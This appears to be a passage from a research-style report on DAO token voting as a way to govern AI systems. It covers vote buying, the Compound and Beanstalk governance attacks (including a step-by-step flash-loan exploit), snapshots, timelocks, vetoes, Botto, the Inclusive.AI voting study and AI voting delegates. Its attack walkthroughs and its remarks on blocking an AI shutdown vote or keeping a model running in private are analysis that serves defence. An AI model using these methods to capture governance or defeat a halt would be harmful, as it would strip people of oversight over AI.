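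A buyer can also rent votes without the tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues describe Paladin Lending, a service that pools holders' tokens and delegates their votes to whoever pays a fee. The renter needs no collateral because the tokens never leave the service's control. Its pools were too small to win a vote on their own. A "Dark DAO", which so far exists only as a prototype, would buy votes secretly, so other voters wouldn't know they had to respond.

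Feichtinger and colleagues judge whether an attack would be profitable by comparing the value of a DAO's treasury with that of its delegated tokens. The treasury of Ampleforth, a crypto project, was worth about five times as much as all its delegated tokens, even excluding the treasury's holdings of Ampleforth's own token. This comparison is less useful for an AI system because an attacker may want the model or want to prevent a shutdown, and the treasury's value reflects neither.

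Blocking a shutdown can cost as much as taking over. If the habitual voters in the example all want to halt an agent, an attacker with 500,000 tokens can force a tie, which defeats the proposal.

### Compound's Proposal 289

Compound is a crypto lending service with 10 million tokens, called COMP. In 2024 a trader using the name Humpy and his group, the Golden Boys, tried three times to get Compound's DAO to invest in goldCOMP, a product the group had designed. Voters rejected the first proposal in May. In July they rejected the second, Proposal 279, which asked for 92,000 COMP, according to Coinspeaker's *Compound Finance Faces Governance Attack from Community Whales*. Fewer people voted against each new attempt.

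Proposal 289, the third, was for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, for one year. This was 5% of all the COMP in existence. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* puts it at 5% of Compound's treasury, whereas Bankless' *Compound Reels as Whale Voter Dominates DAO* puts it at a quarter of the treasury.

Voting opened late on Thursday, 25 July, and ran through the weekend. With 34 minutes left, the proposal had only about 118,600 votes in favor. Another 563,591 then came in, the last of them eight minutes before voting closed. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, with the votes in favor representing less than 7% of all COMP.

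Pahari and colleagues traced the votes to 29 wallets. Over the previous four months, these wallets had received about 564,000 COMP from four centralized exchanges, mainly KuCoin and Bybit, and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. The total is within a few hundred tokens of the entire vote in favor, so hardly anyone else supported the proposal. At the July price of about $48, the purchased tokens were worth $27 million, close to the $25 million in the example above.

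Compound's members saw the danger but underestimated it. In forum posts, they estimated that the group held about 325,000 COMP, less than half the real number. The votes against the proposal would easily have exceeded that. Feichtinger and colleagues' turnout figures imply that about 2.3 million COMP were delegated in March 2024. If the number was similar in July, about a million eligible votes went unused, and fewer than 50,000 of them, cast against the proposal, would have defeated it.

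People disagreed about whether this was an attack. Humpy defended the proposal as a way to earn COMP holders a return, and Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* concedes that it was within the DAO's rules. Critics pointed to the hidden wallets and the late votes. Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* reports that, by some estimates, the money would also have given Humpy enough COMP to influence future votes. But Compound's contracts only counted tokens, and nobody had the power to cancel the result on the grounds that someone had bought it.

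Compound's two-day timelock left time to negotiate. Delegates drafted defensive proposals, including one for a further delay before execution. By 30 July the two sides had agreed that Humpy would withdraw Proposal 289 in return for a different product, which the DAO would control. It would pay 30% of the reserves from Compound's lending markets each year to holders who locked up their COMP. Humpy missed the first deadline but wrote that he "fully approves" the deal, according to CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024).

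Compound's members had to bargain because they couldn't overrule the vote, and a settlement was possible because the COMP hadn't been transferred yet. The settlement kept the Golden Boys from getting the money, but it also promised regular payments to large COMP holders like them. Afterwards, the members voted to appoint someone who could veto future proposals.

### Beanstalk: a majority for one transaction

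Humpy's group needed months and tens of millions of dollars, but the attacker who took over Beanstalk on 17 April 2022 needed a majority only for a moment. Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, and its holders governed it by vote. The attacker used a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the blockchain cancels the transaction, including the loan, so the lender doesn't need collateral. Someone with very little money can therefore briefly control an enormous sum.

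According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attack worked like this:

1. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion.
2. The loan gave the attacker two-thirds of the votes.
3. The attacker used them to approve a malicious proposal, which was supposedly a donation to Ukraine.
4. An "emergency commit" function let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately.
5. The proposal sent Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, who repaid the loan.

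The damage came to about $182 million, of which the attacker made about $76 million.

The attacker needed two weaknesses in Beanstalk. The protocol counted tokens held for only an instant, and it let a large majority skip the wait before execution. The loan would have been useless if the attacker had needed to keep the votes until the next block.

The emergency function was also far too broad, because voters could use it to carry out any proposal, including one to empty the treasury. If it had only let them pause the service, like Liqwid's kill switch, the attacker could not have used it to take $76 million.

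### Snapshots and last-minute votes

Beanstalk could have stopped the flash loan attack by counting only the tokens in a snapshot, a record of how many tokens each person holds at a fixed moment. If the DAO takes the snapshot at least one block after someone submits the proposal, a flash loan can't influence the result, because the borrower has already had to repay it.

A one-block delay, about 12 seconds on Ethereum, doesn't help against someone who already owns the tokens. In a DAO that requires delegation, a large holder can delegate tokens to themselves and submit a proposal before anyone else has time to delegate. In March 2024, six of the 26 DAOs studied by Feichtinger and colleagues had at least one holder with more tokens than had been delegated in total. Eleven of the DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' study of voting rules wait between one and seven days before voting starts, which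 gives defenders time to delegate but also delays urgent decisions.

After the snapshot, attackers can sell their tokens and still vote, so they don't lose money if the price then falls. Many DAOs discourage this by letting anyone cancel a proposal if its author no longer holds enough tokens.

In November 2023, an attacker tried to take over Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned investment service whose DAO still controlled some tokens. The attacker bought tokens, submitted a proposal, voted for it and sold the tokens within about ten hours. Anyone could then have canceled the proposal, but nobody did, and other holders narrowly voted it down.

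Six days later, a second attacker had enough tokens to win a vote. But the day before, members had proposed locking the treasury forever. Voting on that proposal had started before the attacker bought the tokens, so the attacker couldn't block it, and it would have taken effect first and left nothing to steal. The two sides negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker accepted about $10,000 to give up the attack. The DAO then handed control to a multisig of former contributors.

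A snapshot couldn't have stopped Humpy, whose group had been buying for months. The group won by vote sniping, which means holding back votes until opponents have no time to respond. Four of the 48 DAOs have rules against this. Angle, Origin and Frax add two days to the vote if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have defeated Proposal 289. Another DAO, Illuvium, encrypts votes until the end so that nobody can see how many votes they need to win.

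Lido's rule would be a poor choice for a vote on stopping an AI system. Someone who wanted to keep the system running could buy tokens early and vote against the shutdown in the last minute, and supporters of the shutdown could not respond. Extending the vote would treat both sides equally, but the system would keep running during the extension.

### How timelocks perform

In Pahari and colleagues' study, nine of the 24 DAOs that vote on-chain have no timelock, and the others wait between one and three days before carrying out a passed proposal. The wait can be useful even when nobody is attacking. Aave, a lending service, has canceled nine proposals after they passed.

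But a timelock, however long, only works if someone is watching. Synthetify, a crypto service on Solana, had been inactive for almost a year when an attacker bought more of its tokens than the three largest holders had combined. Over two months in 2023, the attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals to see whether anyone would notice. Nobody else voted on any of them, even though each vote lasted seven days. The attacker then hid code for withdrawing the DAO's funds in another proposal, which passed without opposition.

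The people watching also need to know that the proposal can't change. In May 2023, an attacker submitted a proposal to Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of crypto payments. It copied an earlier proposal but added a self-destruct function. After voters approved it, the attacker destroyed the code and put malicious code in its place. As at Bybit, people approved something that looked legitimate, but here the attacker changed it afterward.

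A timelock also delays repairs, so a DAO may lose all its money while it waits two days for an emergency fix. An order to halt an AI agent should therefore be exempt from the delay.

### Locking tokens and lending votes to delegates

Fifteen of the 48 DAOs require holders to lock up their tokens to vote. In some, the tokens stay locked until one or two weeks after the holder asks for them back. In others, holders choose a period in advance and get more votes for a longer one. Curve, an exchange, allows up to four years. An attacker who damages such a DAO can't sell the locked tokens before the price falls. Pahari and colleagues found no case of someone taking over one of these DAOs by buying tokens. Bittensor's conviction rule for taking over a subnet is similar, since a challenger's locked tokens take weeks to gain most of their weight.

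The disadvantage is that most holders don't want to lock up their money. In the median DAO of this kind, holders had locked about 27% of the tokens. Many who want the income from locking use an intermediary, which locks the tokens permanently and gives them a substitute token they can sell at any time. The holder gets most of the income, but the intermediary gets the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the votes in Curve and 46% in Frax. Others control 57% in Angle and 65% in the exchange Balancer. The rule was supposed to give power to people with a long-term stake, but in these DAOs it gave much of that power to companies that vote with other people's tokens.

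Delegation also concentrates power in some DAOs. It should help with low turnout, since holders who don't have time to study proposals can give their votes to someone who does. But in a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates hold a share of the voting power at least five percentage points larger than that of the ten largest direct voters. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap is 19.5 points. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, it has almost no effect on concentration.

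On the Cardano blockchain, ten of the 1,373 representatives hold 48.7% of the active voting power, according to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026). People also rarely reconsider whom they delegate their votes to. Over eleven months, 94% of about 221,000 delegators never switched, even if their representative had become inactive. A vote that someone delegated long ago may no longer reflect what they want, much as Ronin's old signing permission stayed in place after the reason for it had ended.

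Feichtinger and colleagues point out that delegates may also be cheaper to bribe than holders, because they don't own most of the tokens they vote with and lose little if the price falls. But most delegates are publicly known, and they could lose their reputation or face criminal charges for taking a bribe. Software that votes on behalf of token holders might reduce the work of following proposals, but it would create its own problems of concentrated voting power.

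### The record of vetoes

A person or council with a veto can stop a bought majority directly. Of the 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues collected, Pahari and colleagues classify ten as attacks carried out by acquiring tokens. Five of the ten failed, and Pahari and colleagues report that in each of those five, someone trusted could have vetoed the proposal or refused to carry it out. At Venus, a lending service, the holder of the veto canceled a takeover that most of the votes supported.

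The evidence is weaker than it looks. At Indexed Finance, which Pahari and colleagues may have counted among the failures, voters and a negotiated payment saved the treasury. A vetoer may also fail to act, as happened at Yuan Finance, where one let a malicious proposal through. Public lists of attacks also leave out those that a veto deterred, and deterrence may be its most useful effect.

Half of the DAOs in the study vote off-chain, so the signers who carry out their decisions can veto them in practice. CoW, a trading service, and SuperRare, an art marketplace, have tried to reduce this power by letting anyone put down a deposit and declare the result of a vote. Anyone who disagrees can put down a deposit to challenge the declaration. Holders of a different project's token then decide who is right, and the loser forfeits the deposit. This takes power away from the signers but makes the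 DAO depend on another token vote, which someone might also buy.

Fifteen of the 48 DAOs have no such oversight. Seven of these, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, have all three weaknesses that Humpy exploited: tokens that carry votes as soon as someone buys them, no protection against sniping, and nobody who can veto the result. Pahari and colleagues' paper came out in July 2026, but much of the documentation it cites dates from 2024 or earlier, so some of the seven may have changed their rules since.

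A council that can only veto proposals is less dangerous than one like Drift's, which could hand over the whole exchange. But its members could still keep their seats by canceling every proposal to replace them. To prevent this, a DAO can exempt votes on council membership from the veto and let the veto power expire after a fixed term unless voters renew it. An attacker might then try to buy a membership vote first, so those votes need a long delay.

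A council with only a veto can cancel a harmful update to an AI agent, but it can't stop an agent that is already causing harm under rules the voters approved earlier. To do that, it needs a separate power to pause the agent.

### The case for and against token voting

The usual argument for token voting is that the people who decide also bear the consequences. Someone with 5% of a DAO's tokens loses more from a bad decision than someone with a handful, so has more reason to study the question. Anyone can join by buying tokens, without permission or proof of identity, and splitting them among many wallets brings no extra votes. With one vote per person, someone could gain votes by using many wallets, known as a Sybil attack, unless the DAO checked identities. Goldfinch, a lending service, does check them, and only 0.43% of its tokens are registered to vote.

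Holders who lose a vote can also leave. They can sell their tokens, and some DAOs let them take a share of the treasury. A large group left NounsDAO this way, taking its share to a new DAO where each member could cash out. The members of DigixDAO voted to dissolve it and return all its ether, which was worth more than their tokens.

But large holders don't always want what is good for everyone else. *DAO Governance*, a theoretical study of one large holder and many small ones, finds that concentrated ownership slows a platform's growth. The effect is weaker if the platform is large, if the tokens are hard to sell, or if holders have long-term incentives. This supports locking up tokens, although the model doesn't show whether locking still helps when intermediaries do it.

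Buterin has criticized token voting for years, partly because small holders have good reason to sell their votes cheaply, an argument Feichtinger and colleagues summarize. Suppose an attack would halve the token price in the DAO with 10 million tokens at $50. A person with 100 tokens would lose $2,500. But if their votes have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, voting for the attack costs them an expected 25 cents, so they gain by selling their votes for a dollar. An attacker could buy half a million votes from about 5,000 such people for roughly $5,000, while the attack would cost all the holders together $250 million.

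This undermines the claim that voters bear the consequences of their votes. They bear them as a group, but each voter can ignore the effect of their own vote. The example leaves out loyalty, reputation and the difficulty of finding 5,000 sellers, which may explain why bribery played a part in only four of the 28 incidents. Software for buying votes privately would make finding sellers much easier.

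Buterin has discussed several remedies, including limits on what voters can decide and voting systems that don't depend on tokens. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, has one chamber that votes by tokens and another in which each approved citizen has one vote. A DAO can also cap how much of its treasury a single proposal can spend, so that a captured vote does less damage.

Some projects have instead moved power back to a few people. Indexed Finance gave its treasury to a multisig, Compound appointed a vetoer, and by mid-2026 Bittensor had abolished its senate and left upgrades to three key-holders. The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* describes a wider dispute over whether a company and a DAO can run a project together. A small group can respond faster than token holders can vote, and buying tokens no longer gives an attacker control. But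 users then have to trust that group, which token voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

The argument from consequences is weaker still for AI systems. Token holders gain when a profitable agent keeps running, even if it harms people who hold no tokens and so have no vote. Those people can't protect themselves by selling, and if dissatisfied holders leave with a copy of the model, that doesn't stop the original.

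## Botto and Inclusive.AI: who gets a vote on what an AI does

Votes can also steer what an AI system produces. Botto, an image-making AI, has sold pictures since 2021 and learns from its voters' choices. Inclusive.AI, a research project, gave voting tokens to people AI companies rarely consult and asked them how an image model should behave.

### How votes shape Botto's pictures

The artist Mario Klingemann designed Botto and donated its software to the project in 2021. He described it to Fortune (2025) as a machine that makes images and stays alive on the money from selling them. Each week goes roughly like this:

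1. The software generates several thousand images. Fortune (2023) put the number at 4,000 to 8,000.
2. A "taste model", trained to predict how people will vote, picks 350 of them to show.
3. Voters see two images at a time and choose the one they prefer, spending voting points as they go.
4. A leading image goes to auction. The 349 images with the fewest points leave the pool, which stays at 1,050.
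5. The votes influence the next week's images.

The votes influence both the written prompts that produce the images and the taste model that filters them. According to Botto, if a picture of flowers wins many votes, the next prompts contain more floral words and the taste model lets through more floral images.

The taste model discards more than 90% of the images before anyone votes, so voters mostly choose among pictures that resemble earlier winners. In *Botto DAO One Year Anniversary Event* (2022), Klingemann explains that the model also mixes in images unlike anything voters have seen, so that Botto doesn't become repetitive or end up "just trying to please".

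In 2023, people had to buy at least one token, for about 17 cents, to take part. Now anyone who logs in gets 100 free voting points a week, while token holders get one point for each token they stake for the full week, according to Botto's *Voting Points (VP)*. Someone with 10,000 staked tokens has as many points as 100 visitors. But points affect only which picture goes to auction. When the software learns from the votes, each vote counts the same regardless of its points, according to Botto's *FAQ*. Large token holders therefore have much more influence over which pictures Botto sells than over what it makes later.

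However, counting votes equally makes fake accounts more useful. Logging in takes only a social media account or a crypto wallet, so one person could open several accounts and cast extra training votes. Botto cancels a voter's choices if they withdraw their tokens before the week ends, which keeps people from using the same tokens in two accounts, but free accounts need no tokens, so this rule doesn't affect them.

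Voters also have a financial interest in the result. Botto pays 40% of its revenue to token holders who vote, in proportion to the points they spend, so they all earn more when a work sells for more. Klingemann admits that this may leave voters torn between their own taste and what they think will sell. The taste model is trained on both kinds of vote without distinguishing between them.

### What Botto's holders decide and what the team keeps

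Besides pictures, token holders can vote on updates to the art software, exhibitions, collaborations and the management of the token, according to Botto's *Governance* page. Botto's *Project Summary* describes another vote before each 13-week period, in which holders choose a theme from options the software generates. In the last week of the period, the software picks the picture without a vote.

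Visitors with free points can help choose pictures but can't vote on these larger decisions, such as replacing the model that makes the pictures. Botto's *Snapshot Votes* restricts those votes to people who have staked tokens, in proportion to their stake.

The team and its moderators review each proposal before a vote and can ask for changes. Holders vote on Snapshot, an off-chain platform, where two of the project's treasury wallets have administrator rights. Because the vote is off-chain, someone has to write and install any approved change to the art software. According to *Could this be the most influential AI artist ever?*, Klingemann is the only person who works on the AI code. If that is still true, holders who voted to change or stop Botto would depend on him to do it.

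Few figures on participation are available. Goverland, a site that tracks DAO votes, shows results for two parts of a package of economic changes. One part passed with 4.47 million tokens in favor and about 645,000 against, and the other with 4.78 million in favor and about 19,000 against. The quorum is 500,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of the number cast in each vote. Buying 500,000 tokens at the 2023 price would have cost about $85,000. The vote totals count tokens, so the votes could have come from thousands of people or a handful of large holders. The first vote also let a small treasury group move funds between investments and sell minor assets at its discretion.

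Botto is good evidence that votes can train an AI week after week. But a bad vote there usually results in a dull picture, and the project hasn't had to handle a decision that seriously harms the losing side.

### The Inclusive.AI experiment

Inclusive.AI tested whether the same tools could work for people with no financial stake. The published study is *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI paid for it through a grant program on democratic input, according to Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*.

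The researchers recruited through their own contacts, a Facebook page and direct messages. Participants had to be adults who already used a generative AI tool and either came from the Global South or had a visual impairment. Each received $40 for about an hour. Of the 177 participants, 102 came from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and 75 were blind people living in the United States. The University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI* gives a total of 235, and a pilot with 56 people would explain nearly all of the difference.

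The sample was not typical of these groups, which AI companies may rarely consult. About 73% had at least a bachelor's degree, and just over half used tools like ChatGPT almost every day.

Participants looked at images that OpenAI's DALL-E had made for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", a common test for gender stereotypes. They discussed the images with a chatbot and then with each other. Finally, they voted on four options for the model:

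- leave it as it is
- use more information about the user
- track the user's preferences and apply them
- add flags or tags to requests

The system assigned each person at random to one of two voting rules and one of two ways of handing out tokens. Under weighted voting (also called ranked voting in the study), people divided their tokens among the options, and each token counted as one vote. Under quadratic voting, the number of votes was the square root of the number of tokens, so four tokens gave two votes and 16 gave four. People could still show that they cared strongly about one option, but each extra vote took more tokens than the last. Either everyone got the same number of tokens, or 20% of the people got 80% of them, to imitate the advantage of early adopters.

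Suppose five people have 16 tokens each and another 20 people have one each. If everyone puts all their tokens on a single option, the five control 80 of the 100 votes under weighted voting. Under quadratic voting, they have four votes each, or 20 of the 40 votes. This reduces their share of the vote from 80% to 50%, which is still far more than their 20% share of the voters.

### What the voting rules changed

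The voting rules had less effect on the results than the project's early report suggested. *Inclusive.AI*, the early report by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, stated that different arrangements led to different winning options. The published study found a statistically significant effect of the voting rule only among participants from the Global South. Under quadratic voting, the share of tokens they put on the option of using more information about the user was about 11 percentage points lower. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the rule had no effect. Among blind participants, the corresponding probability was about 38%, so there was no clear effect.

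Even the first result is fragile, because its p-value rose to 11%, above the usual 5% limit, when the researchers also allowed for an interaction between the voting rule and the token distribution. Token distribution had no significant effect on its own in either group. The researchers call one effect among blind participants significant, but its p-value was 8%, which is also above the usual limit.

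The average choices suggest that who was voting mattered more. In all four groups from the Global South, tracking user preferences received the largest average share of tokens. Among blind participants, tags came first in three of the four groups, and tracking preferences came first in the group with weighted voting and unequal tokens. These averages count every person equally, so the actual vote totals could have produced a different winner in the groups with unequal tokens.

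Perceptions of fairness varied more. People who used quadratic voting rated the process about 0.4 points fairer on a five-point scale than people who used weighted voting, but they rated it lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties. Equal tokens had a clearer effect. People who had them were almost a full point less worried that the distribution of power would lead to unexpected results. For two other ratings, how decisive and how orderly the process was, the study's text describes an improvement, but its printed numbers are negative.

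The researchers compared more than a dozen ratings, so a few of the smaller differences could be due to chance. A conflicting result from a second study also suggests this. In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), Sharma, Potter and colleagues asked 114 American internet users how an AI model should interpret a video of a presidential debate. Quadratic voting strengthened participants' sense of liberal democracy in that study, but was associated with slightly lower ratings on the same measure in the image study.

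Sharma and colleagues also claim that quadratic voting gave marginalized people more influence than one person, one vote would have. Their experiment can't show this, because it had no group in which each person had one vote, and every participant belonged to an underserved population. Participants mostly enjoyed the process, rating it 6.2 out of 7, but each had tried only one version, and high ratings don't mean that they reached a good decision.

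Some participants doubted that their votes would change anything. One disabled participant expected commercial needs and lack of time to get in the way. The doubt was reasonable because only OpenAI could update DALL-E, even though the proposal was titled "Update Current AI Model".

### Affected people without a vote

Suppose the token holders of a DAO own an AI model that approves loans. They vote on a change that would raise their profits by $1 million a year but make the model wrongly reject 5,000 applicants, at an average cost of $1,000 each. The change does $5 million of harm, yet every holder gains by approving it. The applicants could buy tokens and vote against it, but people who need a loan are unlikely to have money for that, and they may never learn about the vote.

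Giving the decision to applicants alone would create the opposite problem, since they could vote for loans the lender will never recover. Sharma and colleagues suggest a mixed body for this kind of system, in which customers, compliance staff and community representatives vote on what counts as a fair decision. Somebody must first choose the members and divide the votes among them. Allen and colleagues list users, technical contributors, safety researchers, investors and affected communities as possible members of a DAO that governs AI, but leave open how much power each should have.

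Free access is only a partial solution. Visitors to Botto can vote on pictures without tokens, but they have to know about the site and want to use it. Inclusive.AI admitted only people who already used generative AI. A nurse who never uses an image generator but objects to how it portrays her profession would have had no vote in either project.

### What each alternative has to check

Any rule that gives people without tokens a real say has to guard against Sybil attacks, in which one person votes from many accounts.

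| Rule | What someone has to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by tokens | That the account holds the tokens | People without tokens have no say |
| One person, one vote | That each voter is a different person and is eligible | A majority can outvote the few who suffer most |
| Quadratic voting | The same | A small, determined group can get more than its share |
| Random selection | That the list has no fake or duplicate names, and that the person chosen is the one who takes part | A small panel can miss a minority by chance |
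| Reserved seats | That each member belongs to the group or that the group chose them | Someone has to decide which groups get seats |

Quadratic voting looks like a way to limit rich holders without asking who they are, but it needs an identity check as much as one person, one vote does. If a holder has t tokens in one account, they get √t votes. If they split the tokens equally over m accounts, they get

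m × √(t/m) = √(m × t)

Under quadratic voting, someone with 10,000 tokens in one account has 100 votes. If the same person splits the tokens evenly across 100 accounts, each account has 10 votes, for a total of 1,000, as many as 100 honest people with 100 tokens each. Splitting them across 10,000 accounts gives 10,000 votes, the same as one vote per token, and the total can go higher still if the software accepts fractions of a token. Without an identity check, quadratic voting therefore gives large holders who cheat this way more votes than those who are honest.

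Sharma and colleagues could control who took part in the Inclusive.AI study because they had screened everyone. For public use, they propose biometrics or physical ID checks to keep out bots and fake accounts.

They also want to test a rotating panel whose members are chosen at random, like a jury. According to *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in AI, has proposed similar councils for settling trade-offs. Panel members have time to study a question, and nobody can buy a seat in advance. But fake accounts can skew the draw. If one person controls 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts on the list, that person can expect a tenth of the seats.

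Random selection can also leave people out. If 5% of those affected are blind, a random panel of 20 has a 36% chance of including no blind people. Reserved seats solve this, and they need the fewest checks because only the seat-holders have to prove that they qualify. They work best when the affected groups are obvious and already have organizations that can choose a representative. A general-purpose chatbot affects so many groups that any list of seats would be open to dispute.

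Allen and colleagues note that identity checks conflict with the privacy that blockchain communities value, and that the technical solutions are still imperfect. One attempt is World, a blockchain-based identity system co-founded by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Such systems could also distinguish human voters from AI programs. But about 16% of Inclusive.AI's participants declined to state their political affiliation, most of them from countries where revealing it can be dangerous. A strict identity check could drive away some of the people the project wanted to include.

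### Making a developer follow the vote

Even after a perfectly fair vote, a smart contract can pay out a DAO's money but can't retrain a model on a company's computers.

Companies can close this gap voluntarily. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public suggested and voted on principles, and researchers working with Anthropic trained a model on the results. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the standard principles, according to Allen and colleagues. The method worked because the people who controlled the model's weights wanted to try it, and Botto's votes reach its taste model for the same reason.

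The deposit that Allen and colleagues propose for developers who might not cooperate, a penalty known in crypto as slashing, would work roughly like this:

1. The developer puts a deposit into a smart contract.
2. The community votes on how to train the model, for example on which principles to use, and the blockchain records the decision.
3. The developer trains the model and submits a proof that the training followed the decision.
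4. If no valid proof arrives, the contract takes the deposit.

Step 3 isn't yet feasible for the most advanced models. A smart contract can't check the training by repeating it, since every computer on the blockchain would have to do the same enormous calculation. Their survey describes several ways to check smaller AI computations, such as producing a single answer. One is an attestation from sealed hardware, which requires trusting the chip. Another is a cryptographic proof, which doesn't require that trust and is quick to check, but can take far more computing to produce than the work it certifies. A third is for the developer to publish a result and let others challenge it during a set period. This would be hard to apply to training, because challengers need the same inputs and companies usually keep their training data secret. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of a large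 model even if they had the data.

Even a valid proof would show only that the developer followed a procedure, and a model trained on a principle can still violate it. The developer could also run a different model from the one the proof covered, unless sealed hardware confirmed which model was running. And developers add instructions when a model is in use, so a developer could train a model exactly as voters wanted and then change its behavior with a paragraph of text.

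The deposit has to be larger than what the company would gain by ignoring the vote. If ignoring the vote is worth $50 million, a company that loses a $10 million deposit still comes out $40 million ahead. A company also has little reason to agree to a deposit unless a regulator or its customers insist. Losing the deposit wouldn't stop the model either.

A vote to withdraw a model would be easier to enforce than a vote on how to train it, because enforcing it wouldn't require proof of training. Anyone can check whether a public service is still online, so a contract could take the deposit if the service were still running after a deadline. The contract would need a trusted source to report that the service was still running, and it couldn't detect a copy that the company kept running in private.

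## AI delegates: software that votes for token holders

Botto and Inclusive.AI relied on people to cast their own votes, but in a typical DAO holders vote with only about 5% of the tokens. An AI delegate is an AI system that casts or recommends votes for a token holder. If every holder had one that read each proposal and voted as its owner would, the unused tokens would be voted too.

### Buterin's proposal

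Vitalik Buterin proposed a version of this on X in February 2026. A month earlier, he had called token-voting DAOs inefficient and easy to capture and suggested AI as a remedy for decision fatigue, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026).

He argues that the main shortage is attention. A DAO faces thousands of decisions in many fields, and most people lack the time or skill to master even one. They can give their votes to a human delegate, but then they lose their influence over what happens next. Buterin would instead give each person a private language model. Rodrigues (2026), in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*, and Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* describe the main parts of the plan:

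1. The agent infers its owner's preferences from their past messages and other writing, and from values they have stated directly.
2. It votes on routine matters by itself.
3. If a matter is important and the agent is unsure how its owner would vote, it asks.
4. It votes anonymously, using a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic method shows that a voter is eligible without revealing their wallet or their choice.

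Anonymity makes bribery harder because a buyer can't check how someone voted. It also keeps small holders from simply copying large ones.

Some decisions, such as those about job applications or legal disputes, involve confidential information that a DAO can't show to thousands of voters. *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) describes an "LLM shadow" of each person that reads this information and releases only its decision. These agents would run in sealed hardware or use multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without revealing their data to one another. Large groups could then decide matters that now require a small committee. But the owners couldn't check their agents' votes, because they wouldn't see the evidence. Repeated decisions could also gradually reveal the confidential information. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no votes on a salary could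 narrow it to one of 1,024 ranges.

Buterin also suggests filtering out spam with prediction markets in which agents bet on whether a proposal will pass. These would reward proposals likely to win, so in a DAO with a few dominant holders, they would favor the proposals those holders support.

BeTrueCore, a rival project, objects to AI delegates altogether. Its *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* accepts Buterin's account of low turnout but argues that people should cast their own votes, protected by cryptography. That would help people who fear pressure or retaliation, but it wouldn't give anyone more time to read proposals.

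### From digital twins to a pause

The Near Foundation, which supports the Near blockchain, planned "digital twins" that would learn members' preferences and vote on their behalf. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, an essay on a personal website, describes Near's roadmap as moving from AI assistants to AI delegates and eventually an AI chief executive. In the conference talk *H-AI-L to the Chief*, Rettig (2025) said he and his colleagues were building an "AI President" for Near. A working group at House of Stake, Near's governance body, explored an assistant that could summarize proposals, write its own and vote autonomously. House of Stake also started a project with Stanford OpenLab to study and prototype such agents.

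No digital twin appears to have launched by October 2026, and House of Stake's plan for April to December 2026 doesn't mention AI delegates. The plan also paused a program of officially endorsed human delegates because few people used them. Of 425 addresses that had locked tokens to vote, 139 had delegated their votes to someone else, and only 56 had chosen an endorsed delegate. House of Stake concluded that people who lock tokens tend to want direct influence. A personal agent might suit them better than a human delegate because it would follow only their wishes, or they might prefer to keep voting themselves. AI delegates would most need to attract people who never locked tokens, and the figures don't cover them.

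*Lessons Learned* reports that more than 200 AI agents on the platform Event Horizon handled over $204 million in delegated votes at its peak. Another company, x23.ai, provided summaries and other voting tools to 29 DAOs but closed in September 2025, saying that it wanted to work on products with "clearer, repeatable value". These figures come from one commentator and lack independent confirmation. The closure suggests that such tools were hard to sell, but it doesn't show whether AI delegates vote well.

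### The DAO-AI study

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) examines how an AI voter would have handled real decisions. It uses 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs: Aave, Uniswap, Lido, Balancer, Arbitrum, 1inch, Metis and Aura. Just over half came from Balancer and Aura. Most proposals were choices for or against, sometimes with the option to abstain, and 431 offered three or more options.

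For each proposal, four software tools gave a language model, GPT-4o mini, the proposal and its votes, the forum discussion, changes in the lead during voting, and market data from three days before to three days after a vote. The prompt instructed the model to look up similar past proposals and count any as failures if deposits or the token's price fell afterward. The model then had to choose the option that would "maximize the organization's long-term growth" and explain why.

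The agent therefore had no owner. It didn't learn anyone's values, so it would have cast the same vote for a retired teacher with ten tokens as for an investment fund.

The study measured agreement in three ways. The simplest was how often the agent chose the winning option. The other two were calculated for each proposal:

Token agreement = tokens cast for the agent's choice ÷ all tokens cast

Voter agreement = voters who made the agent's choice ÷ all voters

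The agent chose the winner 92.5% of the time, and the other two measures each averaged about 91%. The average human voter sided with the winner 76.6% of the time. Capponi and colleagues take this comparison as evidence that the agent could stand in for an average voter.

But these two percentages aren't directly comparable. The human figure gives each regular voter equal weight, regardless of which proposals they voted on. The study's breakdown by type of proposal allows a fairer comparison:

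| Type of proposal | Number | People sided with the winner | Agent sided with the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| For or against, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| For or against, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

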